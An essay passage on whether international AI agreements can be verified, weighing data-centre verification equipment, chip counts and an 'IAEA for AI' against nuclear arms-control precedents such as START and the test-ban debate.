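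The debate over a nuclear test ban offers a precedent for the point about opponents. Scientists showed during that debate that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to cheat undetected.

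*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a design that might interrupt this cycle. It would put special-purpose verification equipment in data centres and use a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, to test claims without revealing the data behind them. The design is supposed to work even if distributed training loses almost no efficiency, methods improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use the chips for secret work.

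If equipment like this worked, it would weaken the first step in Daley's cycle. A system that reports only yes or no reveals at most one bit each time, so a site that reported every hour would disclose no more than 8,760 bits a year, about a kilobyte. Frequent checks would therefore be compatible with secrecy. If the parties disagreed about whether the equipment could be trusted, they could investigate that without inspecting anyone's models.

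But the equipment would then become the source of uncertainty, and nobody has yet built a complex computer that two rival states both trust. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which falls far short of resisting a hostile government. The people who install and repair the equipment might also see confidential information. *Verification for International AI Governance* itself rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

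States have accepted a good deal of intrusion before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the two countries inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. These are good precedents for counting chips but weaker ones for examining what the chips do, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build better ones.

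For now, secrecy probably prevents the United States and China from closely monitoring each other's computations. It doesn't prevent chip counts, checks that hardware is switched off, or seals on network cables, all of which reveal much less. To make more verification possible, Daley recommends that the two sides test equipment together before they negotiate. Seismologists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles.

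### Does AI need its own IAEA?

Krawec, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, writes that people have often dismissed an "IAEA for AI" as an unworkable analogy. Critics point to differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. Krawec doesn't try to refute them, but argues that they often criticise the organisation as a whole without examining its individual tools. One tool worth copying is the agency's practice of comparing what a state reports with what inspectors find and with other sources, such as news and satellite images. This method isn't specific to uranium, and it means that a false declaration has to agree with two other sets of evidence to go undetected.

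The critics' objection about the political bargain is stronger. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. No comparable exchange exists for AI. The treaty also puts its strictest inspections on countries without the weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the countries leading in AI. Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to join.

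The American-Soviet missile treaties are a closer model, since the two leading powers inspected each other. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of that system, and found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the two countries inspected intermediate-range missiles before they agreed to inspect long-range ones. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, AI inspections would face problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. This is plausible for an agreement that starts with chip counts. But the secure methods of checking chips that this preparation requires still don't exist, and there may not be decades to turn a weak system into a strong one.

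Private ownership matters less than it first appears, because a treaty binds states, and states can pass laws that bind their companies, as they already do for nuclear operators. The bigger difficulty is that a government may not know what its companies are doing. Barnett warns that a company could train and release a dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. A state could then break an agreement without meaning to, so it would need good domestic oversight before its declarations could be reliable.

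*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, which Brundage wrote during the bombing of Iran, raises a different problem. Brundage observed that the IAEA had access and credibility, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but there was still a war. The United States and Israel apparently still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. An AI inspectorate might likewise track the ten largest data centres but be unable to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature.

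Brundage nevertheless supports an IAEA for AI, and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material because so few companies can make them. The argument from Iran limits what an agreement can guarantee, but it isn't a reason to reject inspections, since nobody designed them to settle how governments should respond to the findings. States would still need to decide on penalties, and on what to do about a rival that is following the rules but seems to be preparing to break them.

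Inspectors also depend on a degree of peace that they can't provide. War forced them to leave Iran, and as a result they lost their knowledge of its enriched uranium.
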